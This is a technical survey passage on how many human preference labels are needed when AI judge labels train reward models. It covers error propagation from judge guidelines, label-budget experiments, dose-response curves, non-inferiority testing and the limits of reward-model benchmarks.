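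Rewarding only the verdict can also reward bad reasoning, because there are just two possible verdicts and a judge that guesses is right half the time. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, compared judges' explanations with the short justifications that people wrote for HelpSteer3. They report that 20–30% of correct verdicts came with flawed explanations, even from leading models. In one example, a judge prefers the better of two answers about the French Revolution for its structure and misses the historical errors in the other. The 20–30% figure may be too high, because their method counts an explanation as flawed if it differs too much from the human one, and people can overlook good reasons.

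The researchers used the human justifications to improve the reward. A wrong verdict scored 0, a right verdict scored 1, and a right verdict whose main arguments resembled the human ones received a bonus. Judges trained this way performed better than judges trained on verdicts alone.

Written justifications are expensive, and most datasets don't have them. The team therefore used a small set of human justifications to train another model to predict the reward for the judge's explanations. They then used its predictions to train the judge on a much larger set of labels without human justifications. They kept updating the reward-predicting model as the judge changed. The resulting judge did about as well as one trained with human justifications for every pair.

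### Should the human labels stay in the prompt?

*PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) compared putting human annotations in a judge's prompt with training a model on them. In the task studied, an AI assistant with access to someone's emails and calendar has to write a message that includes what the recipient needs and leaves out what should stay private. For each of 1,350 situations, at least two people compared a pair of messages, marked whether each leaked private information or omitted something important, and explained their choice.

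The team used the annotations in two ways. An untrained judge scored new messages while seeing the human annotations of the two original messages for the same situation. A second judge, trained on the annotations from all the training situations, scored new messages without seeing any annotations. The team then trained small language models by reinforcement learning, using either one judge's scores or the other's as the reward. The table shows how often the models' messages neither leaked nor omitted anything important.

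| Language model | Before training | Reward from the trained judge | Reward from the judge with annotations in its prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 18.9% | 25.8% | 27.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3% | 18.4% | 28.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 19.1% | 26.1% | 32.6% |

Keeping the annotations in the prompt worked better for all three models. Without the annotations, training the models on rewards from the same untrained judge made them worse.

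However, the two judges did not get the same information. The trained one learned only from the preferences and the leak labels, without the written explanations or the omission labels, which Tamber and colleagues thought were too sparse to learn from. Policies trained with it left out important information in 59–62% of messages, compared with 49–52% for the other method. The results were much closer on leaks, which both judges had information about, and the trained judge led to fewer leaks for two of the three models. So the experiment mostly shows that rich annotations are useful, and is weaker evidence about whether to put them in the prompt or train on them.

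The evaluation may also favor the prompt method. The two models that graded the final messages, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had human annotations in their prompts, so they worked much like one of the judges they were comparing.

The choice of method may depend on how many situations have human annotations. The prompt method in this study needs human annotations for every situation used in training, with 2.5 annotators per situation on average, while a trained judge can score situations that nobody has annotated. Skywork's retrieval is a compromise that uses human labels from similar prompts, but it will work poorly where the human set contains nothing similar.

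### One misread guideline, millions of labels

If one of 20 annotators misunderstands an instruction, the mistake affects about 5% of the human labels, and the other annotators' labels may expose it. But a judge model's misunderstanding can affect every label to which the instruction applies. If the instruction applies to 2% of a dataset of 26 million pairs, 520,000 labels could be wrong in the same way.

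Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, measured a mistake of this kind. They asked Llama 3.1 8B to rate the toxicity of chatbot replies from 1 to 5, where 5 meant harmless. With a short description of the scale, the model's agreement with people was −0.54, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The model had partly used the scale backwards. Reversing its ratings raised agreement to 0.39, and giving it the full guideline written for the human annotators raised it to 0.64.

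The researchers could easily find this mistake because they had human ratings for comparison, and a longer prompt was enough to fix it. But for bias and personalization, the other two qualities in the study, the full guideline helped some models and hurt others. Training a short string of numbers to go in front of the prompt, using 9,615 human-rated replies, was more reliable, improving on the short description for all four models and all three qualities.

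Mistakes are harder to notice when the annotators and the judge share the same guidance. In Skywork's process, language models wrote a guideline for each pair, and both the annotators and the judges worked from such guidelines. People rated a sample of these guidelines 4.03 out of 5 on average. If a guideline gives too much weight to detail and the annotator follows it, the human label will contain the same error as the AI label. The two labels will then agree, and the gold reward model will learn to keep other pairs with the same error. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol may miss minority preferences.

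Even guidelines that annotators follow correctly can have unwanted effects. For HelpSteer3, NVIDIA told its programmers to consider whether code had enough comments and followed a good style. A reward model trained only on those labels scored 54.8% on the coding questions in JudgeBench, where only correctness counts. Wang and colleagues suspect the style instructions caused the low score. A judge trained on the same labels could carry a preference for commented, well-styled code into a much larger dataset.

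The errors can also spread to later projects. *S2J* (2025) trains a judge on human labels from HelpSteer3 but also uses a Skywork reward model as a source of reward. Any bias that Skywork's filters missed could pass to that judge, and then to any data it labels.

Some bad labels survived. In the check of the second-stage filter, people disagreed with 14% of the labels it kept. If that rate held for all 26 million pairs, people would disagree with about 3.6 million labels. Many of these may be close calls on which people would also disagree with each other, but the 14% figure doesn't show how many are, or whether the rest share a cause.

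To check the AI judge's guidelines, a developer needs a random sample of human labels that weren't used to guide the judge. At least some of the annotators should choose the answer they prefer without seeing the guidelines. If their choices differ from the judge's in a consistent direction, the guidelines are probably at fault. A few hundred labels are enough to detect a large error that affects most pairs, but not one confined to 2% of them, because a sample of 500 would contain only about ten such pairs.

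## How small a share of human labels is enough?

In published experiments, the share of human labels that was enough ranged from about 6% to more than 30%, largely because the studies used different things as "human" labels and different tests of success. The first few hundred human labels often help the most. For a developer who uses human labels to correct the AI ones, the number of human labels matters much more than their share of the dataset.

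### How to draw a dose–response curve

A dose–response curve plots the quality of a reward model against the number or share of human labels. To draw one, a developer takes a fixed set of prompts and answer pairs, has the judge model label them all, and trains a series of reward models, replacing more of the AI labels with human ones each time. Every run uses the same number of pairs and the same amount of computing, since a better score could otherwise come from more data or longer training. The series should start with only AI labels and end with only human labels. Each point on the curve needs several runs, each with a new random seed and a new random sample of pairs that get human labels.

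A replacement curve swaps human labels for AI labels while holding the total at, say, 20,000 pairs, and shows how much human labeling a developer could save. An addition curve keeps all the AI-labeled pairs and adds human-labeled ones. It shows whether the next batch is worth buying, but part of the gain may come from having more pairs. A control run that adds the same number of AI-labeled pairs instead shows how large that part is.

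A percentage of human labels is also hard to interpret without the total number of pairs. Five percent of 10,000 pairs is 500 labels, while 5% of Skywork's 26 million pairs would be 1.3 million.

The most useful summary of a point on the curve is the share of the gap recovered:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{Q_{\text{mixed}} - Q_{\text{AI}}}{Q_{\text{human}} - Q_{\text{AI}}},$$

where each Q is the quality of a reward model trained on that kind of label. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, gives the same formula for experiments in which a large model learns from a small model's labels. If AI labels alone give 66% accuracy, human labels alone give 76% and a mixture gives 73%, the mixture recovers 70% of the gap. When the two ends are only a point apart, the ratio is mostly noise.

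Some papers instead report the mixture's score as a percentage of the all-human score, which would be 96% here and sounds much better. *MemReward* (2026), which predicts missing rewards in mathematics and question answering, does this. With true labels for 20% of the data, its model scored 2.10 points below one trained with all the true labels, or about 97% of the full score. With 70%, it scored 0.48 points below, or 99.4%. But in a separate test with a small model, replacing every predicted reward with a coin flip lowered the average score by only 1.01 points. Because random labels barely change the score, it can't be used to work out how many good labels are needed.

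### A sweep from 5% to 30%

Xia and colleagues plotted part of a replacement curve for their corrected version of DPO. They used a fixed pool of 14,764 summarization prompts and varied the share with target labels, which again came from Claude Haiku 5.5. The table shows how often Haiku and GPT-6 Luna preferred the policy's summaries to the reference summaries.

| Share with target labels | Approximate number | Plain mixture (Haiku / GPT) | Corrected (Haiku / GPT) |
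|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 740 | 67.1% / 69.5% | 69.5% / 69.9% |
| 10% | 1,480 | 67.9% / 70.3% | 73.4% / 72.5% |
| 20% | 2,950 | 71.8% / 71.9% | 74.6% / 74.1% |
| 30% | 4,430 | 72.5% / 72.9% | 76.3% / 74.8% |
| 100% | 14,764 | 81.6% / 77.2% | – |

Even with 30% target labels, the corrected method is 5.3 points behind the policy trained only on target labels when Haiku is the judge, and 2.4 points behind when GPT-6 Luna is. Haiku's figure is probably too high, because Haiku also supplied the target labels.

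With 10% target labels, the correction did about as well as the plain mixture did with 30%, so it needed roughly 1,480 labels instead of 4,430. The gains from adding labels to the corrected mixture shrank quickly. Going from 5% to 10% took 740 more labels and added 3.9 points on Haiku's verdicts, while going from 10% to 20% took twice as many and added 1.2 points.

There is no AI-only run, so nobody can calculate the share of the gap recovered. The lowest point available is the plain mixture with 5% target labels. Measured from there, the corrected method with 30% target labels covers 63% of the distance to the top. Raising the share of target labels also changed the mix of answers, because the target-labeled pairs came from an existing dataset and the AI-labeled pairs came from the model being trained.

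More human labels did not help every method. When their share rose from 20% to 30%, the score of DIPO, the paper's other method, fell from 69.8% to 68.2% with Haiku as judge and from 67.0% to 63.5% with GPT as judge. Each point comes from only one trained policy, so some of the variation may be due to chance.

### Dividing a budget between cheap and good labels

The fullest study of how to divide a labeling budget is *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024), by Mallen and Belrose. They priced a high-quality label at one unit and a weak label at a tenth of a unit, then tested which combination gave the highest accuracy for each budget.

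The experiments used classification tasks with known answers, such as reading comprehension and science questions turned into yes-or-no form. The correct answers served as the high-quality labels. The weak labels came from a small model, Qwen-1.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, which had been trained on 8,000 correct answers. Llama 3 8B was trained on the weak labels and then on the high-quality ones. The budget included labels used for early stopping, but not the 8,000 answers used to train the small model.

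On average over five tasks, the best plan depended on the budget:

- Up to 64 units, it was best to buy only weak labels.
- From 256 to 512 units, a mixture was best.
- From 1,024 units, it was best to buy only high-quality labels.

Weak labels are right more often than not, so at first they improve the model, and ten of them help more than one good label. After a few thousand, the model has learned nearly all it can from them, and additional money is better spent on good labels. A developer who can afford enough good labels to finish training doesn't need weak ones.

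In a comparison on three of the tasks, the best mixture for a budget of 257 units had about 90% weak labels. If the whole budget was spent, that is about 1,220 weak labels and 135 good ones, and the good ones still took more than half the money. At 1,025 units, the best share of weak labels in this comparison was 30%, so there is no sharp boundary between mixing and buying only good labels.

Larger models needed fewer good labels. On the MMLU knowledge test, 256 or even 1,024 high-quality examples did not reliably elicit Llama 3 8B's knowledge, but they elicited most of the 70B version's knowledge. GPT-4o mini reached 92% with ten examples, the minimum that OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted. Mallen and Belrose caution that OpenAI's own training may have made this test unusually easy for GPT-4o mini.

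Better technique also raised accuracy without a larger budget. Putting two weakly labeled examples in the prompt raised it from 70% to 75% at 65 units. Choosing the second-stage examples by the model's uncertainty gave 79% instead of 77% at 257 units, a difference within the margin of error.

These results don't transfer directly to preferences. A large model has often learned the answer to a science question in pretraining, so a few labels are enough to train it to give that answer. It may not have learned what a particular group of users likes. The price ratio has also changed. By Lambert's estimates, AI labels now cost at most a hundredth as much as human ones. Mallen and Belrose found that the overall pattern didn't change much with the price of weak labels, but AI labels now take up so little of the budget that the main decision is how many human labels to buy.

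*LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification* (2026) supports the basic tradeoff between the quantity and quality of labels. The researchers trained four language models on 1,497 human labels and on the same number of AI labels. The human labels gave scores 2.9 to 3.3 points higher on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. With 7.6 times as many AI labels, the gap shrank to between 1.1 and 2.3 points, and the AI labels cost less than 70 cents in total. This, too, is a classification study, and nobody seems to have replicated the full budget experiment with human preference labels.

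Preference data shows one part of the pattern. In *WorldPM*, 15 million cheap forum labels helped less as the second dataset grew from 7,000 to 800,000 comparisons.

### The last tenth of the human data

In *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, Ashok and May (2024) replaced human-made training examples with synthetic ones while keeping the total number fixed. They used eight datasets, four for checking claims against a text and four for answering questions about a text. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the synthetic examples, and they trained Llama 3 8B on the mixtures.

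On almost all the datasets, replacing up to 90% of the human examples reduced performance only slightly, but replacing the last 10% reduced it sharply. In a closer test of that last 10%, with 5,000 training examples for most datasets, including just 125 human examples (2.5%) reliably beat using none. The pattern held with other models and in Arabic, Georgian and Indonesian.

They also ran an addition experiment. They fitted a curve to the scores of models trained on synthetic data alone, added 200 human examples to a synthetic set, and read off how many more synthetic examples would have given the same improvement:

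| Dataset | Synthetic examples that match 200 human ones (median) | Value of one human example, in synthetic ones |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER (claims) | 237 | 1.2 |
| ROPES (questions) | 6,006 | 30 |
| WANLI (claims) | 16,905 | 85 |
| FairyTaleQA (questions) | 36,901 | 185 |

If a human example costs 100 times as much as a synthetic one, human examples are the better buy only for FairyTaleQA, though WANLI comes close to breaking even. These numbers are rough because the fitted curve is logarithmic. Each doubling of the synthetic data adds the same amount to the score, so a small error in the measured score becomes a large error in the number of examples. For FairyTaleQA, the mean estimate is 281,951, more than seven times the median. Ashok and May advise against taking the figures literally.

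Ashok and May's synthetic examples also differ from AI preference labels because GPT-3.5 wrote the claims and questions as well as the answers. Its questions were longer than human ones and closer to the wording of the source text, so a few human examples also showed the model what human questions look like. When a reward model is trained on mixed labels, the prompts and answers can be the same whoever labels them, so the first human labels might improve the model less. But Ashok and May cite earlier work which found that synthetic data is less useful for subjective tasks, and preferences are more subjective than fact-checking.

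### Can 20% beat 100%?

One experiment with real human preference labels found that 20% of them worked as well as all of them. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, trained a small language model on part of HH-RLHF as a Bradley–Terry reward model. It then labeled the remaining pairs, and a larger model learned from those labels with DPO. Each pair had the weight

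$$C = 2\,\sigma(\Delta) - 1,$$

where Δ is the gap between the small model's scores for the two answers. A gap of 0.8 gives a weight of 0.38 and a gap of 3 gives 0.91, so doubtful labels count for little.

With 20% of the human labels, the method produced a policy that scored 70.3%, while ordinary DPO on all of them scored 69.7%. With 30%, the method did better than training on the full human set in seven of eight comparisons. The exception was OPT-1.3B, an older model, which scored 69.9% on the whole of HH-RLHF with 30% of the human labels and 71.9% with all of them.

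This is less surprising than it sounds, because the full set of human labels is a weak baseline. Two annotators of HH-RLHF agree only about 63% of the time. The small models matched the human labels at nearly the same rate, 63–64%, but their choices were much more consistent, because a model trained on tens of thousands of labels averages out many individual annotators' quirks. Also, 20% of this dataset is 34,000 labels, nearly eight times as many as Xia and colleagues used at 30%.

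The evaluation also leaves some doubt. The scores record how often another reward model rated the trained policy's answer above the answer from the model before DPO. That earlier model had been trained on the answers that each set of labels marked as better, so the policies were apparently compared with different baselines. Afzali and colleagues also ran each experiment only once, and the 0.6-point lead is small.

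*Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) tests a method that learns a score threshold from labeled pairs, then treats single answers from an ordinary training set as good if they score above it and bad if they score below. With 1% of the labels in UltraFeedback, the method beat others that had 10%. It did better with all the labels than with 10%, so 1% was not enough for its best results. GPT-4 supplied the labels in UltraFeedback, so this is only weak evidence about human labels.

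There is less evidence for reward models trained on both human and AI labels. Driss and colleagues added 0, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 science comparisons to 45,000 Arena votes, with three seeds for each amount. This is the right kind of design, but humans labeled both sets, so the experiment tests the effect of topic rather than label source. They also combined 45,000 votes with 110,000 Gemini labels, but tested only that one ratio.

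### Why the answers range so widely

The table compares the results. "No targeting" means the researchers did not pick items where a good label would help most.

| Study and task | Selection rule | Source of the "human" labels | Share and denominator | Measure and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xia and colleagues: summaries | No targeting | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5–30% of 14,764 prompts | Win rate: 5.3 points short at 30% |
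| Xu and colleagues (RLTHF): dialogue, summaries | Likely AI errors | Human labels, 20–25% of them reversed to match a reward model | 6–7% of the full dataset | Win rate: matched the full human set |
| Afzali and colleagues: dialogue | No targeting | People | 20% of about 170,000 pairs | Win rate judged by a reward model: 0.6 points ahead of all-human |
| Lee, Lim and colleagues: chat | No targeting | GPT-4 | 1%, 10% and 100% of UltraFeedback | Benchmark scores: still rising after 10% |
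| Driss and colleagues: expert chat | No targeting, learned weights | Arena visitors | 29% of 155,000 training pairs | Test loss: better than the human votes alone |
| Mallen and Belrose: yes-or-no questions | No targeting in the main test | Correct answers | About 10% of labels at a budget of 257 units | Accuracy: best mixture for that budget |
| Ashok and May: claims, questions | No targeting | Examples written by people | 10% of a fixed training set | Accuracy or text overlap: small loss |
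| *MemReward*: mathematics, questions | No targeting | Correct answers | 20–70% of all rewards | Benchmark score: gap fell from 2.10 to 0.48 points |

The shares probably differ mainly because the mixtures have to match different standards. A full set of noisy human labels is easier to beat, which could explain how 20% beat 100%. Haiku's labels are far more consistent, and Haiku also did the grading, so it is hard for 30% of them to match the full set. RLTHF also had very consistent labels, but it used them where the AI labels were likely to be wrong.

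Whether the share of human labels matters depends on how they are combined with the AI labels. If the two are simply pooled, the share matters because adding AI labels dilutes the human ones. The 33-point formatting bias from earlier sections falls to 31 points with 6% human labels and to 23 points with 30%.

With a statistical correction, the number of human labels matters rather than their share. For a preference near 50–50, the remaining chance error is roughly 2.2 percentage points with 500 relevant human labels and 0.7 with 5,000, whether the AI set has 100,000 labels or 10 million.

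The quality of both kinds of label matters too. Xia and colleagues used deliberately biased judges, and a better judge would leave less for the human labels to correct. When Mallen and Belrose used a stronger model for the weak labels, mixing the two kinds became less important because the weak labels did well alone. In a test by Liu and colleagues, human labels helped much more when the annotators could use search and AI tools.

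Finally, some measures barely change when labels are bad. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a random share of HH-RLHF and trained reward models on the result. Swapping 10% lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points, although by the formula for random errors, the full set of labels had lost about a third of its information. As the share of swapped labels grew, the average gap between the scores of the two answers fell steadily. The correlation between score and length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with 50% swapped. A developer who looked only at accuracy could conclude that very few human labels are enough while the reward model was learning to reward long answers.

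### Running a pilot

Since the answer depends on the judge, the annotators and the task, a developer has to measure it. A public human-labeled dataset makes this cheap. HelpSteer3-Preference has about 40,000 comparisons, and a judge model could relabel all of them for under $400 at Lambert's prices. A pilot could go as follows:

1. Set aside 16,000 random comparisons with their human labels as a test set.
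2. Have the judge label the other 24,000, using the same prompt as in the real project.
3. Train reward models on these 24,000 pairs with 0, 500, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 and 24,000 human labels, combining the labels in the way planned for the real project.
4. Repeat each run at least three times, drawing a new random set of human-labeled pairs each time.
5. Plot accuracy, loss and the preference for longer or more formatted answers, and calculate the share of the gap recovered.
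6. Keep 2,000 human labels and halve the number of AI labels. If the results barely change, the number of human labels matters more than their share, and the curve is a better guide to a larger project.

The test set is large because the differences in accuracy between reward models are small. If two models disagree on 15% of the test pairs, the difference in their accuracy has a margin of error of 1.7 points with 2,000 test pairs and 0.6 points with 16,000. Buying 16,000 human labels just for testing could cost more than the training labels the pilot is supposed to save, which is the main reason to start with public data.

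Drawing a new random sample for each seed also matters. In the study of cybersecurity tweets, the researchers drew the smaller AI-labeled set once and reused it with every seed, so their margins of error don't include the variation between draws. Before comparing annotation methods, Liu and colleagues checked that reward models trained on their three sets of pairs performed similarly. A pilot that compares groups of annotators should do the same.

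Public data may overstate how often the judge agrees with people, because its training data could have included the labels. Each HelpSteer3 label also averages three people's choices, so it costs more than a single person's label and is probably more reliable. A few hundred new labels from the project's own annotators would show whether the judge agrees with them about as often as with the public labels.

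The developer should decide in advance how large an improvement would justify doubling the human labels again. Suppose the threshold is 1 point. If the last doubling added 0.3 points with a margin of 0.6, the true gain is probably below 0.9, and since returns usually diminish, it makes sense to stop. If the margin were 1.7, the true gain could be well above 1 point, so the developer couldn't tell whether to stop. The corrected method of Xia and colleagues gained 1.7 points between 20% and 30%, give or take about 1.6 if the two results are independent, which is too uncertain to show whether the last 1,480 labels were worth buying.

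One small gain isn't a good reason to stop adding human labels. The plain mixture gained only 0.8 points on Haiku's verdicts when the human share rose from 5% to 10%, then 3.9 points when it rose from 10% to 20%. Waiting for two small gains in a row costs more but guards against stopping because of an unrepresentative sample. Vendors deliver labels in weekly batches, so a developer can retrain after each batch and decide whether to stop, if the contract allows ending early.

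The reward model's overall performance can also level off while its performance on one topic is still improving. If medical questions make up 2% of the prompts, 4,000 human labels on randomly chosen prompts include only about 80 on medicine, far too few to correct a moderate bias on that topic. Once overall performance levels off, the developer can stop buying random labels and spend the rest of the budget on human labels for medical comparisons.

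## How can one tell whether it matches a human-trained reward model?

To show that a mixed-label reward model matches a human-trained one, a developer has to decide in advance how much worse it can acceptably be, then collect enough new human labels to rule out a larger gap. A finding of "no significant difference" may only mean that the test was too small. Equal benchmark scores are also weak evidence, because reward models with nearly the same accuracy have produced policies of very different quality.

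### What "matches" can mean

The usual measure is accuracy on held-out human labels: the share of test pairs where the reward model gives the higher score to the answer people preferred. Suppose a mixed-label reward model and a human-trained baseline each get 720 of 1,000 test pairs right. They could still differ a lot, as in this invented example:

| Measure | Human-trained baseline | Mixed-label model |
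|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 pairs | 72% right | 72% right |
| 800 chat pairs | 72% right | 75% right |
| 200 medical pairs | 72% right | 60% right |
| Average confidence in its choice | 72% | 85% |
| Pairs where only this model is right | 75 | 75 |

The two models choose different answers on 150 pairs. Whenever they disagree, exactly one of them matches the human label, and here each does so on 75 pairs. They could disagree on as many as 560 pairs and still have the same accuracy.

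Reward models trained on the same preference data seem to score answers much more alike than other reward models do. *PoEM* (2026) compares the scores of the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model with those of other reward models. The most similar model trained on the same data explained 84% of the variation in Skywork's scores among answers to the same prompt, while the most similar model from another group explained 43%. The models that shared Skywork's data also did better on benchmarks, so the data may not be the only reason for the similarity.

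A reward model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. The mixed-label model in the table has 85% confidence in its choices but is right only 72% of the time. One way to measure calibration is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, where lower is better. If each model has the same confidence on every pair, the baseline scores 0.20 and the mixed-label model 0.22. Overconfidence matters in reinforcement learning because it widens the gaps between scores. The typical gap is 1.7 for the mixed-label model and 0.9 for the baseline, so the mixed-label model's reward has more weight relative to the penalty for drifting from the starting policy.

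A developer may also want to know how well the reward model chooses among many answers. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) tests this on tasks where a program can check the answer. It samples 32 answers to each prompt from one language model, then plots how often the reward model's highest-scored answer is correct as the number of answers to choose from grows from 1 to 32. A good reward model's curve keeps rising. If the curve falls, the extra answers are giving the reward model more chances to pick one it overrates.

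The strictest comparison is to train a policy with each reward model and see which policy people prefer. It is also the most expensive, so most published comparisons measure only accuracy.

### Why "no significant difference" is not a match

Suppose the baseline is right on 72.5% of 2,000 test pairs and the mixed-label model on 72.0%. They disagree on 300 pairs, or 15%. With n test pairs and a disagreement rate D, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about √(D/n), which here is 0.87 points. The 95% interval for the difference is therefore −0.5 ± 1.7 points, or −2.2 to +1.2.

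The interval includes zero, so the difference is not statistically significant, but it also includes a loss of 2 points. With only 200 test pairs, the interval would be three times as wide, and the test could miss even a large loss.

A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the mixed-label model. The developer chooses a margin m, the largest acceptable loss, and assumes that the true loss is at least that large unless the data rule it out. If $\hat d$ is the mixed-label model's accuracy minus the baseline's, the model passes when

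$$\hat d - 1.645\sqrt{D/n} > -m.$$

In the example, the left side is −1.9 points, so the model passes with a margin of 2 points and fails with a margin of 1. In an equivalence test, the mixed-label model also fails if it is better than the baseline by more than the margin. That makes sense if the aim is to reproduce the baseline's behavior, but a developer who only wants a good reward model has no reason to reject a better one.

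How many test pairs does this take? If the two models are really equally accurate, an 80% chance of passing requires

$$n = \frac{(1.645+0.842)^2\,D}{m^2}.$$

| Disagreement between the models | Margin of 2 points | Margin of 1 point | Margin of 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 800 | 3,100 | 12,400 |
| 15% | 2,300 | 9,300 | 37,100 |
| 25% | 3,900 | 15,500 | 61,800 |

With 15% disagreement and a margin of 1 point, the test needs about 9,300 human-labeled pairs. That is more than the 7,000 comparisons in HelpSteer2 and nearly twice the 5,000 human labels used to train the mixed-label model in earlier examples. If the mixed-label model is really half a point worse, which is within the margin, the test needs 37,100 pairs.

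Few published test sets are this large. Driss and colleagues held out 547 pairs for expert prompts and 6,796 for science, mathematics and coding. If two reward models disagreed on 15% of pairs, the difference in their accuracy would have a margin of error of 3.2 percentage points on the first set and 0.9 on the second.

People only need to label the test pairs on which the two reward models disagree, about 1,400 of the 9,300. Both models can score unlabeled pairs, and where they choose the same answer, a human label can't change the difference in their accuracy. However, these labels don't show how accurate or well calibrated either model is overall. A new training run would disagree with the baseline on different pairs, so it would need some new labels.

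### Choosing the margin

*Non-Inferiority and Equivalence Tests in A Sequential Multiple-Assignment Randomized Trial (SMART)* (2017), a paper on clinical trials, calls choosing the margin the most critical and challenging step. Its example is a weight-loss study with a margin of 5.62 pounds, half of a reference value of 11.24 pounds.

A developer can similarly set the margin for a reward model as a fraction of the accuracy gap between training on AI labels alone and training on human labels alone. If AI labels give 66% accuracy and human labels give 76%, a margin of 1 point requires the mixture to recover at least 90% of the gap, while a margin of 5 points requires it to recover only half.

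The margin should also account for how much results vary between training runs. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) uses a margin of 0.005 on a measure that runs from 0 to 1. This value was chosen before any results were computed, partly because it was about as large as the typical variation between random seeds. If retraining the baseline changes its accuracy by 0.5 points, many retrained copies of the baseline would fail a test with a margin of 0.2 points. The formula above covers only the chance in the choice of test pairs, so the developer also needs to train each model several times.

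### The ceiling set by human disagreement

No reward model can predict every human label, because people disagree. On HH-RLHF, two annotators agree about 63% of the time. If every pair is equally contested, a model that always picked the majority's answer would be right about 75.5% of the time, so a score of 74% could be close to the best possible.

Disagreement also makes differences between models look smaller. Under the same assumption, if a reward model picks the majority's answer 2 points less often than the baseline, its measured accuracy is only about 1 point lower. A developer who wants to rule out a real loss of 1 point on such data therefore needs a margin of about half a point, which takes four times as many test pairs as a 1-point margin would.

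Taking the majority vote of three people on each pair would cut the number of pairs needed by about half but triple the labels per pair, so the total number of labels would rise by about 60%. It is usually better to label more pairs, with one label each. A few hundred pairs should still get a second label, because otherwise the developer can't estimate the ceiling.

### Testing the judge as a substitute annotator

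A developer can also test the judge model before training anything on its labels. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a procedure that needs at least three people and typically 50 to 100 items:

1. Have the people and the judge label the same random items.
2. Set one person aside. On each item, compare how well the judge and that person agree with the remaining people.
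3. Calculate how often the judge does at least as well as the person, and how often the person does at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both.
4. Test whether the judge's share is higher than the person's share minus an allowance, which reflects the lower cost of AI labels. The allowance is 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts.
5. Repeat this for each person, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

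Calderon and colleagues tested six language models from 2024 on ten datasets. On nine of these, at least one model passed with at least one prompting method. No model passed on MT-Bench, the dataset closest to preference labeling. MT-Bench was also small, with 120 items and about two labels per item.

The procedure requires the same people to label many of the same items, which rarely happens with preference data. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. The test repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's label, and measures how much the agreement among the three changes. Agreement is measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The judge passes if replacing a person with it increases disagreement by less than 10%, after allowing for chance.

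Newer models often fail this test too. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, the judges passed in 35% of the combinations the researchers tried, and in 47% when each judge used its best prompt. One dataset had known correct answers, so the researchers could use it to check the test itself. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as a typical person, eight passed, while none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

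Passing the test means little when people barely agree with each other. In simulations, even a judge that answered at random could pass once human agreement fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only where agreement is at least 0.2. Most of their datasets of preferences between AI outputs had lower agreement than that.

A judge can also pass overall but fail for one group. On DICES, a set of safety judgments from people of different backgrounds, four judges passed when the researchers pooled all the annotators. When they tested 13 demographic groups separately, three of the four failed among Latinx annotators, and only Gemma-3-12B passed in every group.

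The test is best used to rule out bad judges, because even a clear pass doesn't show that the judge's labels can replace most of a training set. The test replaces one of three labels with an AI label, while a mixed-label dataset may be 95% AI labels. The judge's systematic errors matter much more at that share.

*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) tests for equivalence instead, and sets the margin by how much groups of human annotators differ. That is a sensible way to set it, but a judge would also fail the test for being more consistent than people.

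### When the judge grades its own work

The test becomes circular if the judge that supplied the AI labels also grades the result. Suppose two policies write answers with the same content, but the one trained with the mixed-label reward model formats everything and the other writes plain prose. The judge from the earlier formatting example would prefer the first policy 90% of the time, while people would prefer it only 57% of the time. The first policy learned the judge's bias through the reward model, so the judge would score that bias as an improvement.

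*Preference Leakage* (2025) reports a similar effect, in which each judge model favored "student" models trained on data from a model related to the judge. The bias was hardest to detect on subjective questions, where developers most need human preferences.

A judge from another company helps, which is why Xia and colleagues used a second judge that had no part in training. But using a different judge doesn't remove biases that judges share, such as the preference for markdown, so people should grade at least a random sample of the policies' answers. The developer can then estimate the judge's error on that sample and subtract it, as in the statistical correction described earlier. The developer has to do this separately for each policy, because the judge may overrate only one of them.

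### What the benchmarks measure

RewardBench, released in 2024, was the first widely used benchmark for reward models, but a high score on it has become a poor guide to a model's quality. Liu and colleagues compared 31 leading open reward models and found that those scoring above 90 did not consistently do better on newer benchmarks than those scoring about 80. LDL-Reward-Gemma, with 27 billion parameters, scored 95.0 on RewardBench, while the smallest Skywork-Reward-V2 model, with 0.6 billion, scored 85.2. Yet the smaller model had the higher average on the other six benchmarks in the comparison, 68.6 against 67.0. Frick and colleagues found that the top reward models' RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the quality of the policies trained with those models.

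Its successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), is harder. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real users. Most come with one good answer and three bad ones, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. A small set of questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", tests whether a model gives the correct answers similar scores.

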